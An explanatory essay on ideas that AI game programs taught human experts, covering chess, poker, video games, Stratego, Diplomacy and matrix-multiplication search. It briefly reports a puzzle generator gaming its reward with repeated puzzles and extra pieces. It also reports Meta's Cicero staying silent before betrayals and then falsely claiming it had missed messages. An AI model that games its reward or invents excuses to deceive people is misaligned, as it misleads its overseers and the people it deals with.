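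With the rook on its new square, the push would lose. AlphaZero would advance its central pawn and let the bishop capture it. It would then take the bishop with its rook, lose the rook to a pawn, and capture that pawn with its queen. By the beginner's count, AlphaZero would have given up 6 points for 4 in this sequence and would be 3 behind overall. But its queen would be in the centre of the board, facing a king with little protection, and Nielsen judges that White would win at once.

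Stockfish did not push the pawn and had few other useful moves. It moved the same rook three turns in a row. AlphaZero began attacking on the kingside as well on move 35, won its pawn back on move 37 and won the game on move 57. No program can search every line a few dozen moves ahead, so AlphaZero had to rely on its network's estimate that active pieces were worth more than the missing pawn. Stockfish's formula gave the pawn more weight.

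### What top players took from it

Carlsen said in June 2019 that he had become "a very different player in terms of style", and credited both AlphaZero and the Russian grandmaster Daniil Dubov. Nielsen shows how closely some of Carlsen's games followed AlphaZero's. Against Shakhriyar Mamedyarov, Carlsen gave up a pawn and advanced his rook's pawn to within two squares of the far edge by move 15, trapping a bishop in the corner beside Black's king. Against Levon Aronian, he castled to the more exposed side, where his king had four free squares to Black's two. He used a pawn sacrifice from one of AlphaZero's training games against Wesley So, and repeated the opening of the game described above against Maxim Matlakov.

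Mamedyarov and Aronian both escaped with draws. Carlsen's game against So was also drawn, but it counted as a win for Carlsen because he had Black in a tie-break where Black needs only a draw. Nielsen himself says it would be bold to call the unusual castling better than the traditional plan. These games are good evidence that Carlsen adopted the ideas, but much weaker evidence that the ideas made him stronger. Marginal Revolution doubts that the ideas explain much of his improvement in 2019. It also says AlphaZero has affected chess in general far less than the internet, which brought in more good players and gave them more practice. It gives no measurements to support either judgement.

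Dubov's influence is hard to separate from that of the newer chess programs. In 2019 he introduced a new way of playing the Tarrasch Defence, an opening for Black, with pawn sacrifices and early advances of the rook's pawn. ChessBase's *How the AI Revolution Impacted Chess (2/2)* traces these ideas to the programs and reports that Carlsen used the opening successfully at that year's world championships in fast chess. AlphaZero was never on sale, so its influence spread through published games, *Game Changer* and programs that copied its method, which top players could run at home. In *How the AI Revolution Impacted Chess (1/2)*, Doknjas finds the effect clearest among elite players, who prepare their openings with such programs.

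Stockfish eventually replaced its handwritten formula with a neural network (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026, *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*), but it kept alpha-beta search. In 2017, Silver and colleagues had written that alpha-beta programs with neural networks could not compete with those using faster handwritten formulas, and had presented AlphaZero's search as a way around this problem. Stockfish's later success suggests that the learned judgement of positions mattered more than the search method.

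### When human ideas appear in the network

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, searched AlphaZero's network for concepts that human chess players use. They took positions from human games and recorded the numbers each layer produced. They fitted a probe, a simple weighted sum of those numbers, to predict a concept such as king safety, as scored by Stockfish. If the probe also works on new positions, the layer contains that information in a form that is easy to read out. They repeated this for many concepts, at every layer and at many stages of training.

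The network learned the value of material first. Extra pieces began to influence its estimates after about 2,000 training steps, and by 128,000 steps the relative values of the pieces had settled near the ones people use. King safety, threats and mobility had little influence on its estimates until about 32,000 steps. Sensible opening moves appeared in a burst between 25,000 and 60,000 steps. Before seeing these results, Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author of the paper, compared games between versions from different stages of training. He also found that the network first learned what pieces are worth and then which attacks on a king would succeed.

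AlphaZero learned in an order that resembles how people learn, but its openings developed differently from those in human play. Nearly all early recorded human games began by advancing the king's pawn two squares, and players added alternatives over the centuries. AlphaZero started by giving all 20 possible first moves about the same probability and then narrowed them down.

AlphaZero's opening preferences also varied between training runs. McGourty had written that Kramnik seemed to have "stumbled on the Holy Grail of chess" with the Berlin Defence, because AlphaZero played it so often. McGrath and colleagues trained the program four times. Two runs gave the Berlin move a probability of about 90 per cent, while the other two gave it less than 8 per cent and favoured the main alternative. A program's strong preference for one move may therefore reflect its training history, even when another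 move is about equally good.

A probe can show that a network contains certain information, but not that the network uses it. The concepts also came from people, so this method could not find ideas that people didn't already have.

### Teaching four grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, went looking for such ideas. They began with positions on which two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed, since these were likely to involve something the program had learned recently. For each position they compared the line of play that the search chose with lines it rejected. They then looked for a direction *v* in the network's internal numbers that separated the two at every step *t*:

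v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t)

Here z⁺(t) stands for the numbers along the chosen line and z⁻(t) for those along a rejected one. Many directions satisfy this condition, so the researchers chose one that used few of the numbers. Each direction was a candidate concept that might represent something the chosen plan increases, such as piece activity. They reversed the inequality for plans that prevent something.

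The researchers then filtered the candidate concepts for usefulness and novelty. To test whether a concept was useful, they trained an early, weak version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it and checked whether that version then chose better moves in other positions of the same kind. This removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. To test whether a concept was new, they tried to rebuild its direction from patterns in AlphaZero's games and from patterns in grandmasters' games, and kept it only if AlphaZero's games gave the closer match. This removed 27.1 per cent of the rest. The novelty test is limited by its sample of human games, because grandmasters may know ideas that they seldom get to play.

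Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to solve puzzles based on the surviving concepts. They studied AlphaZero's solutions and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts, without ever being told what those concepts were.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
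| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved it further, to attack a knight, and Black drove it away by advancing a pawn. The bishop then went back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the cover around Black's king, which made the detour worthwhile even though it seems to waste time. White could then give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, 9 points of material for 6, and still stand better. If the pawn had not advanced, the same sacrifice would have lost.

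The overall rise from 25 to 47 per cent is encouraging, but each concept had only about four puzzles before and four after, so one lucky answer moves a score by 25 points. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues give the average gain as 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error (the likely size of chance variation) of 0.12. The usual formula, applied to that mix of rises and falls, gives a standard error of at least 0.3. Chance alone would still be unlikely to explain the gain, but the gain is less certain than the published standard error implies.

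A bigger problem is that the study had no comparison group of grandmasters. The researchers had taught some student networks with random positions from AlphaZero's games, to check that the concepts themselves were helping, but they did not do the same with grandmasters. The grandmasters may simply have learned to look for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and call the study a proof of concept. Also, a position counted as solved when the grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move, so the scores measure agreement with the program and only indirectly measure improvement at chess.

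The grandmasters had to work out the ideas from examples, because AlphaZero cannot explain its moves. Bhaskar and colleagues built a model, QUEEN, to put such ideas into words. It connects a network from Lc0 to a small language model, which learns to describe positions and justify moves. QUEEN then searches ahead, combines its explanations of the resulting positions into a better one, and trains on the result. Over seven rounds of this, its estimated rating rose from 1,782 to 2,697, close to that of a typical grandmaster in fast online games. Language models rated the explanations as fluent, but nobody has yet tested whether people who read them play better.

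### A strong player confused by a new starting position

Chess960 keeps the rules of chess but shuffles the pieces behind the pawns into one of 960 starting arrangements. Memorised openings become useless, while general principles such as controlling the centre still apply. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studies a network with 270 million parameters that plays ordinary chess at about 2,750 Elo without searching ahead. Citing the network's developers, the paper reports that it falls closer to amateur level at Chess960.

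They ran their own experiment to find out why. They used probes like those of McGrath and colleagues to detect six concepts, including control of the centre, in 240 Chess960 positions that strong players had labelled. Probes fitted to ordinary chess were less accurate on these positions. The researchers report a drop of 10 to 20 per cent and conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns. But their detailed results show falls of about 1 to 12 percentage points, depending on the concept and the type of probe. Some of the drop may be a failure of the probes, which, like the network, had not been trained on shuffled positions.

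The fall in playing strength is more telling, because it shows that a network can reach grandmaster level at chess without learning principles general enough to work from a different starting position. However, this network learned by imitating Stockfish's evaluations and had no search to correct its errors. AlphaZero learned through self-play and uses search, so its drop on Chess960 could be much smaller.

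### Puzzles designed to surprise

Feng, Veeriah and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles*, rewarded a model for producing surprising chess puzzles. They first trained it on puzzles from the chess site Lichess, then used reinforcement learning. A position earned 1 point if it had a single clearly best move and that move was counter-intuitive, and an illegal position lost 2 points. They counted a move as counter-intuitive if it looked poor in a quick search by chess programs and proved best only in a deeper one.

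The model soon exploited the reward by producing the same high-scoring puzzle again and again and by adding extra queens and knights to the board. The researchers had to reward only positions that differed from earlier ones and had no more of any piece than a game starts with. After that, the share of counter-intuitive puzzles rose from 0.22 to 2.5 per cent, slightly above the 2.1 per cent among the Lichess puzzles.

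In one puzzle the model generated, White gives check with a rook and leaves both rooks undefended. Black takes one, and White then makes a quiet queen move into the corner that gives up the other. The queen and a bishop are enough to win. Human experts rated the generated puzzles as more creative, enjoyable and counter-intuitive than puzzles from books, and close to classic compositions. Three well-known experts praised the creativity of a selected booklet. The researchers had picked that booklet from a very large output, so it represents the model's best work. About 39 in every 40 positions it generated failed the test for a counter-intuitive puzzle.

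## Poker, video games and other games after 2017

In Go and chess, players can see the whole board, so a program can look for the single best move. After 2017, researchers turned increasingly to games in which players can't see everything, have to act in real time or depend on allies. Programs have since beaten champions at several of these games. A win counts as an AlphaZero moment only if the program used unfamiliar ideas, however fast or accurate its play was. The best evidence comes from experts who saw a program do something they had thought was wrong and then started doing it themselves.

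### Why poker programs play at random

A poker player who bets only with strong hands soon wins very little, because opponents learn to fold. Good play requires a mixed strategy, which gives each action a probability. In rock-paper-scissors, the best mixed strategy is to pick each option with probability one third, which no opponent can beat on average.

Brown and Sandholm, in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (2019), explain that the best game programs approximate a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a player using an equilibrium strategy can't lose on average, whatever the opponent does, as long as the players take turns in any seat that has an advantage.

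Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm built Libratus for two-player Texas hold'em and Pluribus for the six-player game. Both programs learned their strategies through counterfactual regret minimisation, a kind of self-play that starts with random choices. After each practice hand, the program calculates how much more or less each alternative to its decisions would have earned. It adds the difference to a running total, called the regret for that action, and chooses actions with high regret more often.

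In a made-up first hand, folding would have earned $0, calling $50 and raising $40. Choosing at random earns $30 on average. An action's regret is what it would have earned minus that average, so the regrets are −$30 for folding, +$20 for calling and +$10 for raising. In the simplest version of the method, the program ignores negative regrets and chooses among the other actions in proportion to their regrets, so in the next hand it calls two-thirds of the time and raises one-third of the time. Later hands change the total regrets, and the strategy changes with them. Any one of these strategies may be poor, but in a two-player game their average approaches a Nash equilibrium.

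Looking ahead is also harder in poker than in chess. Suppose a program playing rock-paper-scissors assumes in its search that the opponent will choose at random. All three options look equally good, so the program might settle on rock every time, and an observant opponent would switch to paper. Pluribus avoids this problem by letting every player in its search switch between four ways of playing the rest of the hand. Before acting, it also works out what it would do with each hand it could be holding. Computing its basic strategy took eight days on one server and cost about $144, by Brown and Sandholm's estimate.

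### Bets a hundred times the pot

In January 2017 Libratus played 120,000 hands against four professionals and won by an average of 0.147 big blinds per hand (the big blind is a compulsory opening bet). In an interview that Dharna and colleagues quote, Brown recalls that an earlier program's loss in 2015 had convinced the poker community that computers were far from being a threat. The professionals lost to Libratus even though they received a list each evening of every hand it had held that day, which opponents normally never see.

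Players usually bet between a quarter of the pot and the whole pot. Libratus sometimes bet about $10,000 into a pot of $100 or $200. Strong players had ignored such "overbets" because they associated them with bad players who go all in for no reason.

A simplified example shows why they can work. The pot is $100, and the opponent's hand beats a bluff but loses to a strong hand. If the program bets an amount B, a call wins 100 + B against a bluff and loses B against a strong hand. The call breaks even when the share of bluffs among the program's bets is

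B / (100 + 2B)

When the program bets $100 into a $100 pot, a third of its bets can be bluffs, or 50 for every 100 strong hands. When it bets $10,000, just under half can be bluffs, or 99 for every 100 strong hands. In both cases the opponent gains nothing by calling, and the program wins the $100 pot on average with every hand it bets. The larger bet lets it do this with more weak hands. But the program loses $10,000 each time the opponent calls with the best possible hand. If the opponent often holds that hand, the overbet is a bad one, so it is only good in the right situations and with the right mix of hands.

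Brown says the professionals named overbetting as one of the main things they would do more after the match, and that it has since become much more common in high-stakes poker. This is one of the best examples in games of an AlphaZero moment, because experts had rejected the idea, the program found it without studying human play, and experts then adopted it. The evidence is limited, though, because the match tested Libratus's whole strategy rather than its overbets separately, and the account of what professionals adopted comes from Brown, who helped create the program. He also says that professionals now train with poker programs, which would have spread the idea even if few players had studied Libratus.

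Pluribus won by a smaller margin, gaining 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 25, over 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time from a pool of 13. Facebook AI, which developed Pluribus with Carnegie Mellon University, puts this at about $5 a hand if each chip were worth a dollar. Two other professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus, which won 32 thousandths per hand, with a standard error of 15. These figures include a correction that removes much of the luck. Pluribus was very probably the better player, but 10,000 hands leave a lot of doubt about how much better.

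Pluribus's play partly supported what professionals believed. During self-play it tried "limping", entering a hand by matching the big blind, and dropped it for every position except one, as human theory recommends. But it made far more "donk bets" than professionals do, opening a round with a bet after only calling in the round before, a play they had considered a mistake. Darren Elias, who lost to five copies of the program, told Carnegie Mellon that its main strength was its use of mixed strategies. In remarks reprinted by Smithsonian Magazine, he said that people already try to do the same but can't randomise as perfectly or consistently.

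### New ideas or faster hands

Execution matters even more in video games, where players must act within fractions of a second. In December 2018 DeepMind's AlphaStar beat two professionals at StarCraft II, a war game in which players build armies and command many units at once. It won all ten games, which were played on one map with one of the game's three factions. In January 2019 it lost a live exhibition game in which it had to move a camera around the map, as people do, instead of seeing every visible area at once.

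In the ten games it won, AlphaStar averaged about 280 actions a minute, fewer than either of its opponents. Critics replied that the average hid much faster bursts in battle, and that a professional's count includes many wasted clicks while AlphaStar's actions were precise. DeepMind tightened the limits on its speed, and later that year AlphaStar ranked above 99.8 per cent of active human players with all three factions. Because AlphaStar had also learned from human games, its own ideas are harder to identify. The AI researcher Alex Irpan (2019) names its armies of Stalkers, a mobile unit that can teleport short distances, as a possible strategic discovery, but adds that using them this way seems to demand very precise control. If the strategy only works with a machine's control, human players can learn little from it.

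The same question applies to OpenAI Five, which played Dota 2, a game in which two teams of five heroes fight to destroy a building in each other's base. On 13 April 2019 it beat OG, the world champions, by two games to none. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that the game was restricted to 17 of its 117 heroes and left out items that let a player control several units at once. OpenAI Five used scripts written by people to choose which items to buy. It reacted in 217 milliseconds on average, against about 250 for a typical person, and received all the visible information at once, while people have to click around to find it. Berner and colleagues don't think these differences gave it a significant advantage.

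Dotabuff (2019), a Dota statistics site, concluded that OpenAI Five won mostly through correct split-second decisions, such as which enemy to attack and how long a hero would survive. Most of its strategy looked like what people had arrived at over 15 years. The site noticed three differences:

- **Movement.** Its heroes switched between the three lanes of the map much more often than human players' heroes do.
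- **Resources.** It shared gold and experience more evenly. Human teams feed their "core" heroes and leave "supports" poor.
- **Buybacks.** It often paid to revive dead heroes at once, early in the game, when people usually save the gold.

During the match, Greg Brockman of OpenAI wrote in a post quoted by Player.One that humans in test games would laugh at the buybacks and then lose. The best evidence that the program taught human players something comes from Jesse "JerAx" Vainikka of OG. In LiquidDota's *Jerax Interviewed after playing OpenAI*, he said, "I definitely don't think the human way is correct," and gave the sharing of resources as his example. The program strengthened a suspicion he had long held. According to Dotabuff, a human team had reached second place at the 2015 world championship with similar constant movement.

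These ideas may also depend on how the program was trained and which heroes were allowed. Berner and colleagues rewarded the program for collecting resources, among other things, as well as for winning, and they say this probably influenced its style. Several readers of the Dotabuff article argued that heroes missing from the pool of 17 would have stopped its early group attacks. The match couldn't show whether sharing resources evenly is better in the full game.

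The public then had four days to look for weaknesses. OpenAI Five won 99.4 per cent of 7,257 games, though opponents abandoned 3,140 of them. It won 99.0 per cent of the rest. Twenty-nine teams beat it, 42 times in all. According to ONE Esports, one team won ten games in a row by avoiding group fights, attacking along separate lanes and using invisibility, which the program handled badly. JerAx had noticed a related weakness when the program announced a 95 per cent chance of winning against OG. He thought it was estimating its chances against a copy of itself and underrating OG's.

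Brown and Sandholm suggest that people learned to beat the StarCraft and Dota programs because their training, unlike that of two-player poker programs, was not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium. OpenAI Five also fell well short of the best possible play. Berner and colleagues trained a second version from scratch in two months, which beat the first in over 98 per cent of games.

Part of the dispute over speed doesn't apply to a newer program that plays Generals.io, an online war game in which each player secretly directs armies across a grid and tries to capture the enemy's base. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) report in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* that their program beat the two highest-rated humans by 189 games to 67 and by 32 to 18. Every player gets one action every half-second, so the program can't have won by taking more actions, although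 it may have used each half-second better. One part of its network seems to track where the hidden base could be. After the program had met the enemy but before it had seen the base, that part pointed to the right area or one next to it 79 per cent of the time. The result is strong, but it isn't yet an AlphaZero moment because Straka and colleagues describe no strategy that experts had thought wrong.

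### Stratego: bluffs that experts thought too risky

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of different ranks and tries to capture the opponent's flag. Players learn a piece's rank only when it fights. There are more than 10^33 possible arrangements, compared with 1,326 possible starting hands in Texas hold'em, so the search methods that worked in poker are not feasible.

DeepMind's DeepNash learned Stratego by self-play and used no search. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) presents it as the first AI to reach human expert level in the game. DeepNash won 42 of 50 games on the website Gravon. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, point out that most strong players had left Gravon by then and that DeepNash's opponents didn't know they were facing a program.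 DeepNash later lost to most of the top players it met at the 2023 world championship.

Sokota and colleagues built a stronger program, Ataraxos, for a tiny fraction of the cost.

| | DeepNash | Ataraxos |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play games in training | 5.5 billion | about 160 million |
| Training cost at 2025 prices | $3 million to $4.5 million | less than $8,000 |
| Searches during play | No | Yes |
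| Demonstration games at a world championship | 19 wins, 9 losses (2023) | 38 wins, 2 losses (2025) |

Before each move, Ataraxos uses a network to guess the opponent's hidden pieces many times. For each guess, it plays the game forward up to 40 moves and estimates the result. It then shifts its move probabilities towards the moves that did best, but only part of the way. When Sokota and colleagues removed the term that keeps the new probabilities close to the original ones, its rating fell from 2,218 to 1,733, below the 2,095 it reached with no search. Without that term, the search had relied on quirks of its own network that real opponents don't share.

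Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, winning 15, drawing four and losing one. Niemeijer had three weeks, knew that the program wouldn't adapt to him and earned extra money for each win. Still, playing 20 games against one person is a much weaker test than facing a specially trained adversary like the one that exposed KataGo's weakness in Go.

Players who watched Ataraxos described several habits that go against expert practice. It often puts its flag in a back corner, which people consider hard to defend, and places valuable pieces near the front. It tries some bluffs that people think are far too risky, but uses other common bluffs less often than people do. When it is losing, it stalls so persistently that some players find it rude. These habits fit the idea of an AlphaZero moment because Ataraxos learned without human games and beat the best human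 player. But Sokota and colleagues didn't test each habit separately, and they give no evidence that players have copied them.

Other programs have had similar success in games with hidden information. One of them, Obscuro, plays a version of chess in which players see only the squares their pieces can reach. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2025) reports that it beat the top-ranked player 16 games to four.

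### Where self-play stops working

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players control European powers, make alliances and then reveal their orders at the same time. Nobody can win without some cooperation, which undermines the guarantee that makes self-play so effective in games between two opponents.

Brown and Sandholm use the Lemonade Stand Game to illustrate the difficulty. Several players each choose a point on a ring and want to be as far as possible from the others. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many. If each player independently works out a different equilibrium and takes a place in it, two of them may end up side by side, even though each equilibrium is correct on its own.

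Self-play hides this problem because every player is a copy that picks the same answer. Suppose two allies can coordinate through signal A or signal B, scoring 1 if they choose the same one and 0 if they don't. An untrained program happens to choose A 55 per cent of the time. When it is paired with a copy of itself, A scores 0.55 on average and B scores 0.45, so training makes A more likely, which raises A's average score further. The program ends up always choosing A and gets a perfect score in self-play. If people always use B, training has reduced how often the program matches them from 45 per cent of the time to never.

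Anton Bakhtin and colleagues at Facebook ran into this problem in 2021, when they trained a program from scratch on Diplomacy without messages. Its style of play was incompatible with that of programs that had learned from human games. Allowing messages makes the problem worse, because two copies rewarded only for winning have no incentive to keep using English words in their usual sense. The same caution applies to Ataraxos's results in Hanabi, a card game in which partners give each other limited hints. Its average of 24.65 points out of 25 in the two-player version came from games with a copy of itself, so it doesn't show how well the program would interpret a human partner's hints.

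This is less of a problem in six-player poker, probably because players are not allowed to form alliances and so depend little on shared signals.

Meta, as Facebook's parent company is now called, solved the problem for its Diplomacy programs by tying them to human play. A network first learns to predict what people would do, giving each action *a* a probability h(a). The program then chooses actions in proportion to

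h(a) · exp(Q(a) / λ)

where Q(a) is the score it expects from the action and λ sets how closely it sticks to human habits. With a very large λ, the program imitates people. With a small one, it mostly goes for the highest score. Suppose people choose the usual move 99 times in 100 and an odd one once, scores run from 0 to 1, and λ is 0.01. The odd move becomes the program's favourite only if it is expected to score at least 0.046 more. The program can still surprise people, but it needs a reason to, and it goes on expecting other players to act like people.

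Meta's Diplodocus, which plays without messages, produced several such surprises. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Meta's programs, describes them in the account by Dharna and colleagues. When it played Germany, it built mainly ships, although people play Germany as a land power. This left its border with France badly exposed, but most French players didn't attack because a German navy didn't threaten them. As England, it once abandoned its entire homeland for safer territory and later took it back.

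In another game, it seized one of Zijlstra's home centres and then repeatedly gave his units support they didn't need. He took the support as an offer of friendship, lowered his guard and suffered a crippling attack. The trick depended on his understanding the signal, so a program that had developed a private code through self-play could not have relied on it.

Zijlstra has copied part of this. When under attack, he now heads for regions that are easy to defend, such as Scandinavia, and puts less effort into saving his home centres. He says this helped him match the program for a long time in one tournament. He suspects the program's full German opening would improve his average, but he won't play it because he hates throwing away a game he might otherwise have done well in.

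Cicero, Meta's program for the full game of Diplomacy, also negotiates in English. In 40 online games it scored more than twice the average of its human opponents. Meta trained it to send messages that matched its plans, and a filter blocked any that would hurt its position. If it was about to betray someone, every honest message failed the filter, so it sent nothing. Afterwards it often apologised for not having seen the other player's message in time. People write this in real games, and Zijlstra found that it worked surprisingly well, as long as Cicero didn't use it twice on the same player. The excuse came from human data, but the advantage of staying silent came from combining honesty with a filter for strategic value.

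### Which games produce surprises

Few of the ideas that experts took from these programs were beyond human imagination. Poker players knew about overbets, and any Diplomacy player can abandon a home centre. People avoided these choices because they often go badly, and in a game with luck or hidden information it takes many attempts to learn that they work on average. Dharna and colleagues similarly argue that reinforcement learning favours the best average result, while people give more weight to the worst case. Go players resisted the fifth-line shoulder hit because of a rule about territory, but that rule also kept them from trying the move often enough to learn whether it worked.

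Programs are therefore most likely to find surprising strategies where habit has kept people from testing an option that a program can test millions of times. This can happen even in simple games. Dharna and colleagues describe M-FOS, a small program that learned to play repeated games such as the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate with or betray each other. On its own, M-FOS found a way to extort cooperation that theorists had first described only about ten years earlier.

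In games decided by speed and precision, a program can become champion without needing new ideas, so observers struggle to tell which of its odd choices are good. In games where partners matter, a program also needs to know how people behave, which it can't learn from self-play. Sokota and colleagues add a practical condition that someone must be able to build a fast and accurate simulator of the problem. They used one general method for Stratego, Hanabi and the Chinese card game dou dizhu, but had to train it anew for each game.

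## Matrix multiplication: one problem, three kinds of system

Researchers have applied three kinds of AI to matrix multiplication: a game player modelled on AlphaZero, a program that evolves code, and a language model that writes proofs. That makes it a good problem for comparing them. A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. Computer graphics, scientific simulations and neural networks multiply matrices constantly, so even a small reduction in computation is useful.

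### How seven multiplications replace eight

The schoolbook method computes each entry of the product of two matrices by multiplying a row of the first by a column of the second, number by number, and adding the results. For two n×n matrices, each of the n² entries takes n multiplications, so the method uses n³ in total, or eight for 2×2 matrices.

In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. If the matrices have entries a₁₁ to a₂₂ and b₁₁ to b₂₂, the seven products, as Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, give them, are:

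- P₁ = a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂)
- P₂ = (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂
- P₃ = (a₂₁ + a₂₂)b₁₁
- P₄ = (a₁₂ − a₂₂)(b₂₁ + b₂₂)
- P₅ = (a₁₁ + a₂₂)(b₁₁ + b₂₂)
- P₆ = a₂₂(b₂₁ − b₁₁)
- P₇ = (a₂₁ − a₁₁)(b₁₁ + b₁₂)

Adding and subtracting these products gives all four entries of the answer. The top right entry, for instance, is P₁ + P₂. If the first matrix has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) and the second has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), then P₁ is −2 and P₂ is 24. Their sum is 22, which matches the standard calculation, 1 × 6 + 2 × 8.

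Strassen's method uses more additions than the schoolbook one, so it wouldn't be worth using on 2×2 matrices of numbers. But the entries can themselves be blocks of a much larger matrix, and adding two large blocks takes far less computation than multiplying them. The method can then multiply the blocks in the same way, and so on down to single numbers. It works on blocks because every product keeps the a's on the left and the b's on the right, and order matters when multiplying matrices, unlike numbers.

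The same reasoning applies to any scheme that multiplies m×m matrices with r multiplications. Applied recursively, k levels deep, it multiplies n×n matrices, where n = mᵏ, with rᵏ = n^(log r / log m) multiplications. The exponent of matrix multiplication, ω, is the lowest power that methods can get arbitrarily close to. It can't be below 2, because the product has n² entries.

| Scheme | Multiplications for 4×4 | Exponent | Multiplications for 1,024×1,024 |
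|---|---|---|---|
| Schoolbook | 64 | 3 | 1,074 million |
| Strassen, used twice | 49 | 2.807 | 282 million |
| AlphaEvolve | 48 | 2.792 | 255 million |
| AlphaTensor, modulo 2 only | 47 | 2.777 | 229 million |

Theorists already had much lower exponents than these. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) gives the last two records before OpenAI's work as 2.371339 and 2.371177. The methods behind those records save work only on matrices far too large for any computer, so researchers continued to search separately for good schemes for small matrices.

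### AlphaTensor: a game for one player

AlphaTensor, which DeepMind presented in October 2022, finds schemes by playing a game on a three-dimensional array of numbers. For 2×2 matrices the array has 4 × 4 × 4 cells, one for each combination of an entry from the first matrix, one from the second and one from the answer. A cell starts at 1 if the schoolbook method adds the product of its two input entries to its answer entry, and at 0 otherwise, so the game starts with eight 1s.

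Each move stands for one multiplication. The player picks a combination of a's, a combination of b's and the entries of the answer that will use their product, and the game subtracts the move's effect from the array. The player wins when every cell is 0. The player loses a point for each move, so the scheme with the fewest multiplications scores highest.

Strassen's P₁ shows why the game is hard. It goes into the top-right and bottom-right entries of the answer. Playing it clears one of the eight 1s but puts wrong values into three cells that were 0, so the array has ten non-zero cells and looks further from a win. Later moves cancel the errors. A player who insisted on reducing the number of non-zero cells at every move would clear one cell at a time and end up with the schoolbook method.

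For 4×4 matrices, the array has 4,096 cells. A move consists of 48 whole numbers, each from −2 to 2, which gives more than 10³³ possible moves. AlphaTensor therefore used its network to sample moves and ran Monte Carlo tree search only on those. It trained on its own games and on artificial puzzles, which DeepMind made by adding random moves together so that the solution was known in advance.

AlphaTensor's 47-multiplication scheme for 4×4 matrices works only modulo 2, an arithmetic in which the only numbers are 0 and 1, and 1 + 1 = 0. Unwanted terms that appear twice cancel, so an entry with an extra 2a₁₁b₂₂ is right modulo 2 but wrong in ordinary arithmetic. DeepMind acknowledged in a 2025 announcement, quoted by members of the Lean community (2025) in their online forum, that AlphaTensor had improved 4×4 multiplication only in binary arithmetic.

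AlphaTensor also lowered the record for multiplying 5×5 matrices modulo 2 from 98 multiplications to 96. Within days, Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer of Johannes Kepler University Linz reduced it to 95 by transforming AlphaTensor's scheme until one multiplication became unnecessary. AlphaTensor's search had come close to a better scheme without finding it.

### AlphaEvolve: rewriting the program that searches

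AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind announced in May 2025, evolves computer programs. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) describes a system that keeps a population of programs, uses language models to propose changes, scores the results and builds the next generation from the best. The language models' parameters don't change during this process, whereas AlphaTensor's network had to be trained on the problem itself.

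*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) calls AlphaEvolve's approach to matrix multiplication a "meta-search". While AlphaTensor chose the numbers in a scheme directly, AlphaEvolve rewrote a program that searches for them. The program scored higher when it found a scheme that needed fewer multiplications.

The resulting scheme multiplies 4×4 matrices of complex numbers (numbers built with the square root of −1) using 48 multiplications. The previous best for general number systems was 49, from using Strassen's method twice. Anyone can check such a scheme by multiplying it out, and a member of the Lean community did so with computer algebra software.

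Dumas and colleagues then showed that the complex numbers were unnecessary. They found a change of coordinates that turned every coefficient into an ordinary fraction while keeping the scheme correct and the number of multiplications the same. Their version with the fewest operations, including additions, takes about 7n^2.7925 operations to multiply two n × n matrices. The equivalent version of Strassen's method takes about 5n^2.807, so the new scheme uses fewer operations only for matrices with at least several billion rows.

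Whether AlphaEvolve was first is also in doubt. Dumas and colleagues note that an earlier publication had announced a similar result. Others pointed to a 1970 method by Abraham Waksman that needs only 46 multiplications. Waksman's method assumes that ab equals ba, so it works for a 4×4 matrix of numbers but not for a matrix of blocks, and it gives no exponent. It is therefore not a real precedent for AlphaEvolve's 48-multiplication scheme, but it does mean that the popular description of that scheme as the first improvement on Strassen for 4×4 matrices needs qualifying.

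Hassabis's comparison with Move 37 fits only in part. The new scheme uses 48 multiplications, beating a record of 49 that had stood for 56 years, but there is little sign that experts had thought 48 impossible. Chess and Go masters had reasons to reject the moves that surprised them, whereas here people had simply failed to find a better scheme.

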